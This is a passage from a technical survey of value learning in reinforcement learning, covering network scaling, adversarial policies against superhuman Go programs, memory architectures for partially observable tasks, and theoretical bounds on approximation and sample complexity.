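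The final program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone had 3,055. Taken literally, this gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Search corrects the network's values by looking far enough ahead to find captures and other consequences that the network misses, and by averaging over many positions. Averaging 1,600 estimates with independent errors would make the typical error 40 times smaller, but any error shared by all the positions would remain. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi.

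### Whether bigger networks help

In supervised learning, larger networks usually do better, and by predictable amounts, but the effect of network size has been much less predictable in value learning. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that it is still hard to add parameters without making performance worse.

One suspected cause is *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn. A common type of hidden unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If training pushes a unit into that range for every input, its gradient is also zero and it can never recover. Large weights have a similar effect because a step of the usual size changes them by only a small fraction. Supervised training normally ends before this matters, but a value network must keep learning because its targets change for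 as long as the policy does.

Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues measured the effect in 2024 by training a network on a long sequence of image classification tasks, each with two new categories. Its accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% by the 2,000th, which is about as accurate as a linear classifier. Regularly resetting a small fraction of the least useful units prevented most of the decline. Resetting whole layers also helps some Atari agents, provided they keep their replay memory and use it to retrain those layers.

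Another remedy is to replace regression with classification. The designer divides the range of possible values, say from 0 to 100, into bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin. The estimate is the average of the bins' values, weighted by these probabilities. Training spreads each target over the nearest few bins and compares the result with the network's probabilities using the *cross-entropy* loss, the standard loss for classifiers. With squared error, a target that is wrong by 1,000 produces a gradient a thousand times as large as one that is wrong by 1. With cross-entropy, the gradient on each output is limited. The estimate also can't leave the range of the bins, which rules out soft divergence if the designer sets the range correctly. Jesse Farebrother and co-workers found in 2024 that this change improved both performance and scaling in several domains, including Atari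 games and robotic manipulation.

Changes to the architecture have also helped. *Layer normalisation* rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread, which stops them from growing along with the weights. *Residual connections* add a layer's input to its output, so that information and gradients can bypass the layer. BRO and SimBa, both from 2024, use both techniques. BRO, whose critic has about 5 million weights, learned near-optimal policies for simulated humanoids and dogs, which had been very hard for earlier methods without a model. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead removes a random set of connections before training starts.

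Most value networks still have only two to five layers. In 2025 Kevin Wang and co-workers trained networks with up to 1,024 layers to reach goals in simulated mazes and manipulation tasks, and these performed 2 to 50 times as well as shallow ones. Their critic learns to recognise which future states belong to the same trajectory as the current state and action, which is again a classification task with no bootstrapped target. Standard methods that bootstrap gained little or nothing from more than about four layers in the same tests, so the result is stronger evidence about the training target than about depth.

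The right network size for learning bootstrapped values depends on how the network is trained. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) studies how to divide computation between a larger network and more updates per transition. Larger batches of transitions quickly made the Q-function less accurate with small networks but not with large ones, so large networks could make use of the larger batches.

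*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits formulas to small training runs of an actor-critic algorithm and uses them to predict larger runs in two games with computer-generated levels. The predictions of performance, the best settings and how best to allocate computation held for runs with up to 100 times as much computation. A run guided by these predictions set a new record in Craftax, the harder of the two games. Elo ratings were much easier to predict than average scores. The best network size in Craftax did not rise steadily with computation, so having more computation does not necessarily call for a larger network.

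These results suggest that larger value networks help once their outputs, gradients and units are controlled. It is still unclear how far this extends beyond games and simulated robots.

### Positions that superhuman Go programs misjudge

KataGo, a free Go program built on AlphaZero's methods, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat it. The opponent does not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to prevent its capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

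More search did not remove the weakness. The attack still won games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, over 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used. Search can correct an error only if the network assigns the right value to some of the positions reached, and the network evaluates the ring incorrectly in nearly all the relevant continuations.

Such rings are rare in self-play, so even a large error on them barely changes the average training error. An opponent that can create a ring in nearly every game makes these positions far more common, so the concentrability problem arises again, this time because an opponent chooses the states.

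KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results by training new attackers, one of which won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 simulations per move. The developers then added positions from that attack. Another new attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, the most recent one tested, even at 65,536 simulations per move.

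The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a network built from a transformer instead of convolutional layers. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the reliable new attacks again used a ring, with different shapes of stones inside it. Those shapes make little difference to correct play, and a human player can easily handle all of them.

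## Networks with memory in place of histories, from 2015

An agent without the probabilities needed to compute a belief can instead train a network to turn its history into a list of numbers and predict values from that list. Histories with similar lists get similar values, so the agent does not have to learn about each history separately.

### Three ways to store the past

The simplest method is *frame stacking*, which gives the network the last k observations at once, as DQN does with four frames. The agent cannot use earlier observations, and the network's input grows with k.

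A *recurrent network* carries a list of numbers h from step to step and updates it with the latest action and observation:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule for beliefs, except that training determines f. The list stays the same size however long the history gets. To learn f, the training algorithm traces each error back through the earlier updates, and the error signal tends to shrink at each one. If every update passes on 97% of the signal, 22% is left after 50 steps and 0.05% after 250. The best-known recurrent design, *long short-term memory* (LSTM), slows this decay with gates that can leave stored numbers almost unchanged.

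A *transformer* keeps a separate record of every step, consisting of a key kᵢ and some content vᵢ. At the current step the network computes a query q, gives each record the weight

wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

where d is the length of the query, and averages the contents with these weights. This operation, called *attention*, links the current step directly to any earlier one, so the training signal need not pass through all the steps in between. The cost is that step T involves T comparisons, and a whole episode about T²/2.

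Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, compare how the costs of the last two designs grow. The table adds frame stacking.

| Design | Storage after T steps | Work to play T steps | Can training process all steps in parallel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last k observations | k | kT | Yes |
| Recurrent network | Constant | T | No |
| Transformer over the full history | T | T² | Yes |

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested small networks in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*. The recurrent state stays at 3.1 kilobytes however many steps the network runs. The transformer's records grow by 6 kilobytes per step and would reach about 5 gigabytes after a day at ten steps per second.

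### Flickering screens and stale memories

*Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) replaced one layer of DQN with an LSTM and gave the network one screen at a time. It hid part of the state by blanking each screen with probability 0.5. In flickering Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the recurrent network averaged 12.1 and a network with stacked frames averaged −9.9, although both had access to the last ten screens.

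Over ten flickering games, the recurrent network did significantly better than the frame-stacking network only in Pong, and significantly worse in Beam Rider. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence has no systematic advantage over stacking the same frames. But when they trained both networks on complete screens and then tested them on flickering ones, the recurrent network lost less of its score.

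Recurrence also made training slower. A training pass took 9 milliseconds for a non-recurrent network given one frame, 77 for an LSTM trained on sequences of 10 steps and 205 for one trained on sequences of 30. Choosing an action took about the same time in every case.

Replay memory creates a further difficulty, because training on a sequence from the middle of an episode requires the recurrent state at that point. Hausknecht and Stone set it to zero, which makes it hard to learn connections longer than the ten steps they trained through. An agent can instead store the state with the transition, but the weights keep changing, so the current network would have produced a different state. Kapturowski et al. (2019), in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, studied this staleness and reduced it by running the current network over some earlier steps before training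 on the rest. Their agent, R2D2, was the first to exceed human-level performance in 52 of 57 Atari games. Atari is a limited test of long memory, though. Hausknecht and Stone could not identify any of DQN's 49 games in which four screens left the state partly hidden.

Transformers were at first too unstable for reinforcement learning and often learned nothing. *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) moved the normalisation layers and added gates, so that the network initially reacts mainly to the current observation and learns to use its memory later. The resulting agent, GTrXL, beat LSTMs on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments.

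Esslinger, Platt and Amato (2022), in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, applied attention to the last k observations and trained the Q-values at every position in the window instead of only the last. A window of 50 observations then gives 50 prediction errors per pass. Early positions have few observations before them, so the network also learns to estimate Q-values from short histories. The network learned faster than recurrent DQN and had higher success rates on nearly all the tasks tested.

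### Remembering and assigning credit

A long task can be hard because the agent must remember something from long ago, or because its actions are rewarded only much later. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines a length for each difficulty. A policy's *memory length* is the number of recent steps its actions depend on. The *credit assignment length* is the smallest number of future steps over which the best action earns more reward than the alternatives. The 20-state combination lock has a memory length of 1, because the agent sees its state, and a credit assignment length of 20.

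To test memory and credit assignment separately, they used two versions of a T-shaped maze. In the passive version, the agent learns at the start which arm of the T contains the goal, walks down a corridor, and has to turn the right way at the end. It gets a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule, so a wrong move in the corridor lowers its reward immediately. The credit assignment length is therefore 1, while the memory length is the whole episode. In the active version, the agent must first step left, away from the corridor, to learn where the goal is. This move is rewarded only at the end, so both lengths equal the whole episode.

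| Agent | Passive maze | Active maze |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Solved at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps | Failed at 250 |
| LSTM | Faltered at 250 | Failed at 250 |

The passive maze with 1,500 steps has more than 10⁹⁰⁰ possible sequences of moves, but a good agent has to remember only one bit from start to end, which the transformer learned to do. In the active maze with 250 steps, the transformer had enough memory and reached the junction, so Ni and colleagues attribute its failure to credit assignment. Two layers worked better than one at lengths up to about 100, but neither two nor four layers solved the long mazes. Transformers also needed more data than LSTMs on most simulated robot tasks that need only a short memory, such as working out hidden velocities from positions.

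The length at which an agent fails depends on the details of the task. Hwang and colleagues changed the maze's state description and rewards, and in their active version an LSTM did well at lengths up to 400 and declined at 600. Their own method did well in both versions at every length from 200 to 600, although they report only the better of two runs. It encodes each transition as a list of numbers and adds the lists up:

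mₜ = E(x₁) + E(x₂) + … + E(xₜ)

The sum doesn't depend on the order of events. This loses nothing if the hidden part of the state never changes, because Bayes' rule then multiplies one factor per transition, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. In the tiger problem, for example, if the agent only listens and E is +1 for a growl on the left and −1 for one on the right, the sum determines the belief. If the hidden part can change during an episode, the order usually matters and a sum is not enough.

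### Why a short memory can be enough

Compression works if it merges only histories that call for the same decisions. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of detail in a summary of history. The least detailed summary preserves only the Q-value of each action. A richer one also predicts the next reward and the next summary. The richest, like a belief, predicts the next observation as well. An agent may therefore be able to act optimally with far less information than a belief contains.

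*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* gives a condition under which the last few steps are enough. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi require that different beliefs lead to noticeably different observations. Let b and b′ be two beliefs, and let Ob and Ob′ be the probabilities they give to each possible observation. The problem is *observable* with constant κ if, at every step and for every pair of beliefs,

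‖Ob − Ob′‖ ≥ κ · ‖b − b′‖

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute differences. In the tiger problem, listening is right 85% of the time. Raising the probability that the tiger is on the left by 0.1 raises the probability of a growl on the left by 0.07, so κ = 0.7 while the agent listens. With a coin toss in place of the growl, κ would be 0.

Suppose one agent starts with the correct belief and another gives every state the same probability. They see the same actions and observations, and both apply Bayes' rule. The expected distance between their beliefs after t steps is at most

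(1 − κ⁴)ᵗ · S

where S is the number of states. The wrong starting point therefore fades exponentially fast. In the tiger problem, beliefs of 0.97 and 0.5 that the tiger is on the left become 0.999995 and 0.9998 once both agents have heard five more growls on the left than on the right. With two states and κ = 0.7, the bound guarantees an expected distance below 0.01 after 20 steps. With κ = 0.1, it takes about 53,000.

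A planner can therefore ignore everything before a recent window and pretend that the belief was uniform when the window began. For a known POMDP with S states, A actions, O observations and H steps, this gives a policy within ε of the optimum in time

H · (OA)^(C · log(SH/ε) / κ⁴)

where C is a constant. The exponent corresponds to the length of the window. A table of full histories has about (OA)^H entries, so doubling the horizon squares its size. Here, doubling the horizon lengthens the window by only a fixed number of steps. The running time is *quasipolynomial*, which means that the exponent grows like a logarithm instead of staying constant. The theorem does not restrict how the hidden state moves, and a designer can often raise κ by installing better sensors.

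A matching lower bound shows that the logarithm is necessary under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that a certain basic logic problem takes exponential time. If the hypothesis holds, no algorithm can always find such a policy in time (SAHO)^x when x grows more slowly than log(SAHO/ε)/κ, so planning in polynomial time is impossible in general, even when κ is a constant such as 0.5. The power of κ in the exponent is still an open question.

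When observations carry no information, κ is 0, the bound on the distance never falls, and old actions can matter indefinitely. An older proof that planning is NP-hard uses such problems, where the planner must find the best sequence of actions without feedback.

It is also not enough for every two states to have clearly different observation probabilities. Suppose state 1 produces observation A or B with equal probability, state 2 produces C or D, state 3 produces A or C, and state 4 produces B or D. Any two of these states differ clearly, but an agent that considers states 1 and 2 equally likely expects all four observations with equal probability, and so does one that considers states 3 and 4 equally likely. Golowich and co-authors prove that planning under this weaker condition can still take exponential time.

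The T-maze is partially observable because the corridor looks the same whichever arm contains the goal. A window of recent observations must reach back to the clue at the start, however long the corridor is. In *Beyond Sliding Windows*, Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues (2025) let the agent choose which stored observation to discard at each step. Two slots are then enough for a corridor of any length, one for the clue and one for the current observation. They trained agents on mazes of length 16 and tested them on mazes a million steps long. With four possible observations, two slots have up to 16 different contents, compared with up to 4.3 billion for a window of 16.

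Learning where to cut off the history can be hard. In *Learning to Focus*, De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek (2025) tried two ways of helping a transformer find the relevant steps in 26 Atari games with little training data. A learned cut-off often removed useful steps. A smooth weighting, highest at a learned distance into the past, raised the average score from 0.13 to 0.23, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level.

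### Language models as policies over histories

A language model is the largest current example of a network replacing a table of histories. It chooses the next *token*, a word or part of a word, given the text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A tabular policy would need to store a row of 100,000 probabilities for each text, whereas a single transformer can compute the row for any of them. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning without a learned value function, but the policy still has to cover all these texts.

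Which curse applies depends on the task. A model that only has to continue the text faces the curse of dimensionality, because the text is a fully visible state with 1,000 variables. An agent that repairs software faces the curse of history, because the text is a record of its commands and their results, and much of the program's state stays hidden.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a language model as a stateless function, because every call starts from scratch and can use only what is in the *context window*, the limited amount of text the model can read at once. An agent that works for days produces more text than fits in this window, so its developers have to decide what to do with the rest.

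*MemAgent* (2025) gives a language model a fixed-length memory written in ordinary text. The model reads a long input in chunks and rewrites the memory after each one. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for its final answer. Computation grows in proportion to the length of the input instead of its square. Full attention over a million tokens requires about 500 billion comparisons, while reading them in chunks of 5,000 with a memory of 1,000 tokens requires about 3.6 billion.

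### A summary of fixed size

Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea on agents that learn from reward alone. Their network attends to a buffer of up to 32 recent steps and to a summary made up of four lists of 256 numbers each. When the buffer is full, the network writes a new summary from the old one and the buffer, then empties the buffer. All this takes up 249.9 kilobytes, however long the task lasts.

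Every agent trained on tasks of at most 500 steps, and some tasks then ran for 4,000. In Key-to-Door, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and then a door, and should remember where both are. In MazeRunner, it has to reach a series of goals in a hidden maze, using unfamiliar controls. The table shows how many doors or goals the agents reached in 500 steps.

| Memory | Storage after 4,000 steps | Doors, first 500 steps | Doors, last 500 of 4,000 | Goals, last 500 of 4,000 |
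|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed summary and buffer | 249.9 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 |
| Full-history transformer | 24.58 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Recurrent network | 3.1 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 |
| Last 40 steps | 246.1 KB | 24.1 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Buffer only | 249.9 KB | 2.0 | 2.9 | 19.2 |

The full-history transformer had all the information but did worse than a recurrent network with about one eight-thousandth of the storage. One likely reason is that it had to process histories eight times as long as any in training, while the summary agent never attends to more than 40 items at once. The same problem may have affected the agent with the 40-step window, so its low scores are not a clean measure of how much a summary helps.

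The fixed summary also has drawbacks. It limits only the memory used while acting, because training still goes back through every update to the summary over a whole task. When the room's layout changed during a run, the agent recovered in only about a third of the new layouts, although every other type of memory did worse.

### When the summary drops a detail

Information in a rewritten summary has to survive every rewrite until the agent needs it. A run of 4,000 steps with a 32-step buffer has 124 rewrites. If each rewrite kept a given fact with probability 0.99, the fact would survive all 124 of them 29% of the time.

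Losing information matters less if the agent can find it again. In Key-to-Door, the agent can search the room again, though this takes time. In a T-maze with a corridor of 128 cells, the clue appears only once. Wang and colleagues' agent, using its summary, chose the correct arm every time. An agent trained to use only the buffer chose correctly 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

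The agent also relies on its summary when the summary is wrong. When the researchers replaced the summary in Key-to-Door with one from a different room, the agent tended to go first to where the key had been in that other room.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-Remember*, measure such losses with *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Let a be the correct action, h the history, o the current observation and m the memory. Then

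I(a; h | o) = I(a; m | o) + I(a; h | o, m)

The left side is the information the history adds about the action beyond the current observation. The first term on the right is the part retained in the memory, and the second is the part lost. In one of their tasks, a robot watches a video of a cube being either lifted or pushed with a peg, and must then move the cube the same way. The scene it sees after the video is the same in both cases. If the two are equally common, a robot that forgets which video it saw loses one bit and can only guess.

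A fixed rule for choosing what to remember can easily discard the wrong part of the history. For example, keeping the frames in which the most pixels changed preserves a change in lighting but may miss a button press. Yu and colleagues train a small network to select the fragments of past images that best predict the correct action. The network repeatedly keeps half of a batch until 64 fragments remain from the whole history. On 16 robot tasks that require memory, this method had an average success rate of 38.6%, compared with 17.9% without memory and 32.2% for the best method that compresses the history into new numbers.

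Learning what to keep is itself a problem of credit assignment, because a note may prove useful only many steps later. Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, address this for a language model that reads scientific papers in chunks and keeps at most 256 tokens of notes. A second model, which stays fixed, uses the notes to extract facts from each chunk. Let F(t, j) be its score on chunk j with the notes written after chunk t. The credit for rewrite t is

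Σⱼ [ F(t, j) − F(t−1, j) ], summing over the current chunk and all later ones

Suppose a rewrite records what an abbreviation stands for. This doesn't help with the current chunk or the next, but it raises the score on a later chunk from 0.2 to 0.8. The rewrite then gets a credit of 0.6. A method that used only the current chunk's score would give it no credit and might learn to leave such details out.

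Training with this credit shortened the notes from an average of 202 tokens to 43 and improved the extraction. On relations between entities, the *F1 score* rose from 15.5 to 26.5 out of 100. This score combines the share of extracted facts that are correct with the share of correct facts that are extracted. The design of *MemAgent* reached 24.9 with the same second model, so most of the gain does not depend on this form of credit. On website privacy policies, a kind of document neither system had trained on, the system trained with this credit scored 22.9 and the *MemAgent* design scored 2.2. Badly formatted output accounts for some of that gap.

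An agent can also keep its complete history. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) stores the history outside the context window and lets a language model search it for words or phrases. Reinforcement learning trains the model to act, summarise and search, with a single reward shared by all three. Both before and after this training, the method had a higher average accuracy across five tasks than four alternatives, which included summarising the past and blanking out old results. The archive grows with the task, but text takes little storage. The agent can recover a detail missing from its summary, provided it searches when the detail is needed and uses the right words.

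## What theory promises for approximate values, from 2019

Experiments show that value networks can learn particular games and control tasks, but not what performance a designer can rely on in other tasks. Theorists have made considerable progress on this since 2019, and their results address three separate questions: whether a small network can closely approximate the true values, whether a learner can find that network from a reasonable number of samples, and whether a computer can do the necessary calculations in a reasonable time. A good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others. Long and Han call the corresponding errors approximation, estimation and optimisation error.

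### Networks that grow slowly with the dimension

In 1993 the statistician Andrew Barron proved that small networks can approximate certain functions of many variables. Long and Han give a modern version. Suppose that a function f is an average over a possibly infinite collection of hidden units:

f(x) = average of a(ω) · σ(ω·x)

Here ω lists a unit's input weights, a(ω) is its output weight, and σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If we draw m of these units at random and average them, the expected squared error is at most B²/m, where B measures the size of the output weights. As with Rust's random points, the error of an average depends on the number of draws and not on the dimension. At least one set of m units must have an error no larger than the expected error, so a network of m units can reach this accuracy.

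With B = 1, a typical error of 0.01 takes 10,000 units. For the robot arm's twelve state variables, those units have 130,000 weights, compared with 10¹² cells in the ten-bin grid. But B can be large, and for some families of functions it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Barron's theorem also doesn't establish which MDPs have value functions with a small B.

Jentzen, Kleinberg and Kruse (2025), in *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes*, start from the MDP instead. They consider a family of problems with d = 1, 2, 3, … continuous state variables and show that some network approximates Q⋆ to within ε using at most

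c · dᶜ · ε⁻ᶜ

parameters, where c depends on neither d nor ε. The theorem has five main conditions:

- Small networks can approximate the reward function and the function that turns a state, an action and random noise into the next state. Their size grows at most polynomially in d and 1/ε.
- The largest possible reward grows at most polynomially in d, and the steepness of the reward function does not grow with d.
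- The list of actions is finite, and both the list and γ are the same for every d.
- If two nearby states receive the same action and the same noise, the distance between them grows by a factor of less than 1/γ per step.
- The error is a root mean square over states, weighted by any distribution chosen in advance, and not the largest error.

The fourth condition keeps Q⋆ from becoming too steep. It allows a difference between two starting states to grow at every step, as long as discounting shrinks its effect faster, so that the total effect stays finite. With γ = 0.99, the difference can grow by at most about 1% per step. A balanced pole whose tilt grows by 5% per step violates the condition.

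The proof turns a planning algorithm into a network. A planner like sparse sampling estimates a value by averaging over random next states. If it makes its random draws once and keeps them, the estimate becomes a fixed calculation of transitions, rewards, sums and maxima. A network can do all of these. For example, the maximum of x and y is y + σ(x − y), where σ(z) = max(z, 0). An ordinary sampling tree would grow too quickly as ε shrinks, so Jentzen and colleagues use a *multilevel* method, which uses many samples for crude estimates and only a few for the small corrections that deeper levels add.

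The theorem gives no value for c, so it doesn't predict the network size for any actual problem. It also doesn't show that training would find the network. The proof constructs the weights from networks for the rewards and transitions, without using any data.

### Why the 1989 bound still holds

This does not contradict Chow and Tsitsiklis, who proved that smooth problems can require exponentially many queries. Their theorem is about how much an algorithm has to look up, and a network can exist even if no one can find it. In Kearns and colleagues' tree with one rewarded leaf, the path to the reward is a sequence of H left-or-right choices, and a short formula can compute every value from those choices. A planner still needs about 2^H queries to discover them.

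The two theorems also cover different problems. The 1989 adversary can add or omit a small pyramid in each of exponentially many cells. If N cells can vary independently, there are 2^N such problems, and specifying one takes N bits. A network with polynomially many parameters of ordinary precision can't store that many bits, so it can't describe the transitions of most of these problems. Jentzen and colleagues exclude those problems by assumption. The 1989 theorem also allows continuous actions and measures the largest error over all states.

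Long and Han show that the amount of data needed can depend heavily on whether error is measured by its average or its largest value. They consider functions suited to kernel methods, which also describe very wide networks under certain training conditions. With n data points, the average error falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so 16 times as much data halves the bound. For some common kernels, the guaranteed bound on the largest error can't fall faster than n^(−α/(2d)), where d is the dimension and α is a constant. Halving that bound takes at least 2^(2d/α) times as much data, which grows exponentially with d.

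A bound on the average error is enough if the data cover the states that policies can reach, a condition called concentrability. In *Neural Network Approximation for Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Jiao and colleagues (2023) derive error bounds under a partial version of this condition, for networks that learn from a fixed dataset. Their general bound still suffers from the curse of dimensionality, but the curse is weaker when the data have a low intrinsic dimension. For instance, pictures of the robot arm may have thousands of pixels, but six joint angles determine them all if nothing else in the scene changes.

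### Good features that do not help

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, showed that reinforcement learning can take exponentially many samples even when the learner is given d features, a weighted sum of them is close to Q⋆, and only the weights are unknown. In ordinary regression, a number of samples polynomial in d would be enough to find the weights.

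The construction uses the tree with one rewarded leaf and gives each state a random direction in d-dimensional space as its features. In high dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular. With about 11,000 features, each of the million leaves of a 20-step tree can have its own direction, and no two of these directions have an inner product above 0.1 in absolute value. A 100-step tree has about 10³⁰ leaves but needs only about 55,000 features.

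Suppose the weights at each level of the tree equal the features of the one state that leads to the reward. The weighted sum is then 1 for that state, which is correct, and between −0.1 and 0.1 for all the others, whose true value is 0. An agent with these weights would act perfectly, but a learner has to find them. Seeing a reward of 0 at one leaf rules out almost no other leaf, because the weights that would be right if the reward were elsewhere also predict roughly 0 there. The learner therefore has to try leaves one by one, even if it knows all the transitions.

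If the weighted sum were exact, each observation would give a linear equation for the weights, and d independent equations would determine them. The small error of 0.1 makes these equations useless. Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2013 that polynomially many samples are enough when the sum is exact and the problem is deterministic.

Du and colleagues also show that a simple formula for the best policy is not enough for efficient learning. In the same tree, a single feature can be +1 for left and −1 for right. One weight per level then represents the best policy exactly, since the weight's sign gives the correct turn at that level. The learner only has to find 20 signs, but there are about a million combinations to search. One demonstration by an expert would reveal all 20 signs.

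### A secret among a million actions

Exact linearity does not guarantee efficient planning either once some outcomes are random. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proved that even with a simulator, a planner can need a number of queries exponential in the smaller of d and H. In the paper's problems, the best action is only slightly better than the others at the last step, and random rewards make the difference hard to detect.

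*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that having a clearly better action in every state does not make learning easy for an agent without a simulator. In the paper's counterexample, the same action a⋆, unknown to the learner, is best in every state. Each action a has a known unit vector v(a), and the inner product of any two different vectors lies between −1/6 and 1/6. About 4,000 dimensions are enough for a million such actions.

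The state records the latest action, b. The episode starts in a random state, and p(b, a) stands for v(b)·v(a) + 1/3, which lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Before the last step, the agent has three kinds of move:

- Taking a⋆ gives a reward of p(b, a⋆) and ends the episode.
- Repeating b gives a reward of 1/8 and ends the episode.
- Taking any other action a costs p(b, a)/3. The episode continues in state a with probability p(b, a) and otherwise ends.

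It is best to take a⋆ immediately, so a state a that the agent can move to has the value v(a)·v(a⋆) + 1/3. The value of taking a wrong action a in state b is therefore

Q⋆(b, a) = −p(b, a)/3 + p(b, a) · [ v(a)·v(a⋆) + 1/3 ] = p(b, a) · v(a)·v(a⋆)

The cost of the action cancels the 1/3, leaving a weighted sum of the known features p(b, a)·v(a), with v(a⋆) as the unknown weights. The same formula holds for a⋆, and one extra feature handles repeated actions. Taking a⋆ is worth at least 1/6, repeating b is worth 1/8, and any other action is worth at most 1/12, so the best action is always better than the others by at least 1/24.

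But a wrong action carries the same penalty and the same chance that the episode continues, whichever action is a⋆. The learner gets information about a⋆ only by trying it or by reaching the last step, where rewards depend on a⋆. In a 21-step episode, its chance of reaching the last step is at most one in a million. It also takes fewer than two actions per episode on average, so it needs at least 250,000 episodes for an even chance of trying a⋆. Every 200 additional features double the number of possible actions, and every additional step halves the maximum chance of reaching the last step.

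The same problem is easy with a simulator, because the learner can go straight to the last step, collect about 4,000 rewards and solve for the weights. A simulator hardly changes the number of samples that tabular methods require, so this advantage is specific to function approximation.

Both constructions have exponentially many actions, and Wang and colleagues left open whether a modest number would be enough. Later in 2021, Weisz and two co-authors proved that planning with a simulator can still take exponentially many queries with as few actions as the fourth root of d. Their result doesn't require a clear gap between the best action and the rest.

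### Conditions that limit the samples

In the secret-action problem, the formula is linear only for the optimal values, because the cancellation depends on them. A *linear MDP* has more structure. Its rewards are linear in the features, and so are its transition probabilities:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a)·μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a)·μ_d(s′)

The learner knows the features φ but not the functions μ. The expected value of the next state is linear in the features for any value function, even a completely wrong one, so the learner can fit every Bellman update exactly.

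| What is exactly linear in the features | Samples with a simulator | Samples without one |
|---|---|---|
| Q⋆ | Exponential | Exponential |
| Q⋆, and the best action is clearly best | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Q⋆, and the problem is deterministic | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Rewards and transition probabilities | Polynomial | Polynomial |

Long and Han describe an algorithm for linear MDPs that explores with bonuses and needs on the order of d³H⁵/ε² samples. With ten features, 20 steps and a permitted loss of 2 out of a possible 20, that is 800 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is a lot for ten features, but it does not depend on the number of states. However, the linear MDP assumption excludes nearly all deterministic problems of interest, because in a deterministic linear MDP the agent can reach at most d different states after the first step.

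A weaker condition, *Bellman completeness*, requires that a Bellman update of any function the approximator can represent gives another function it can represent. The two-state example that diverged fails this condition, even though its values w and 2w can match the true values exactly. With γ = 0.99, an update turns them into 1.98w and 1.98w, which the approximator cannot represent unless w = 0. Enlarging a network never makes it worse at representing Q⋆, but the network can lose completeness because it must also be able to represent the updates of all the added functions. Long and Han found little research on which rewards and transitions produce completeness.

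A planner with a simulator can also succeed if the features can represent the Q-function of every policy. Weisz and colleagues report that small approximation errors are tolerable, but the guaranteed loss can be about √d times as large as the error, where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features, an error of 0.001 becomes a loss of about 0.1. Guaranteeing a loss close to the original error again requires exponentially many simulator queries.

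In a factored MDP, the learner can estimate several small tables instead of one large one, and Lu and colleagues save further samples by using each query for several tables. Suppose the robot arm's six joints moved independently, and each had ten angles, ten velocities and three torques. Each joint's table would have 300 rows, for 1,800 in all. Because a query sets the inputs of all six joints at once, 300 queries would cover every row. If tables share inputs, the learner can't choose their rows independently, so Lu and colleagues solve a graph-colouring problem to decide which tables to sample together.

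### Few samples but too much computation

Nan Jiang and colleagues introduced a broader condition, *Bellman rank*, in 2017. It uses a matrix with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate Q-function. Each entry is the candidate's average Bellman error over the states that the policy reaches at a given step. The Bellman rank M is the number of linearly independent rows. It is small for linear MDPs and when a few underlying states produce many different observations, such as camera images.

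Their algorithm keeps a list of candidates, one of which it assumes to be Q⋆, and repeats three steps:

1. It picks the candidate that predicts the highest total reward and runs the corresponding greedy policy.
2. If the policy earns what the candidate predicted, the algorithm stops.
3. Otherwise, the candidate must have a Bellman error at some step under this policy. The algorithm discards every candidate with an error there.

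The chosen candidate had no error under the earlier policies but has one under the new policy, so the new row is linearly independent of the earlier ones. Without sampling noise, there can therefore be at most M such rounds for each step of the episode.

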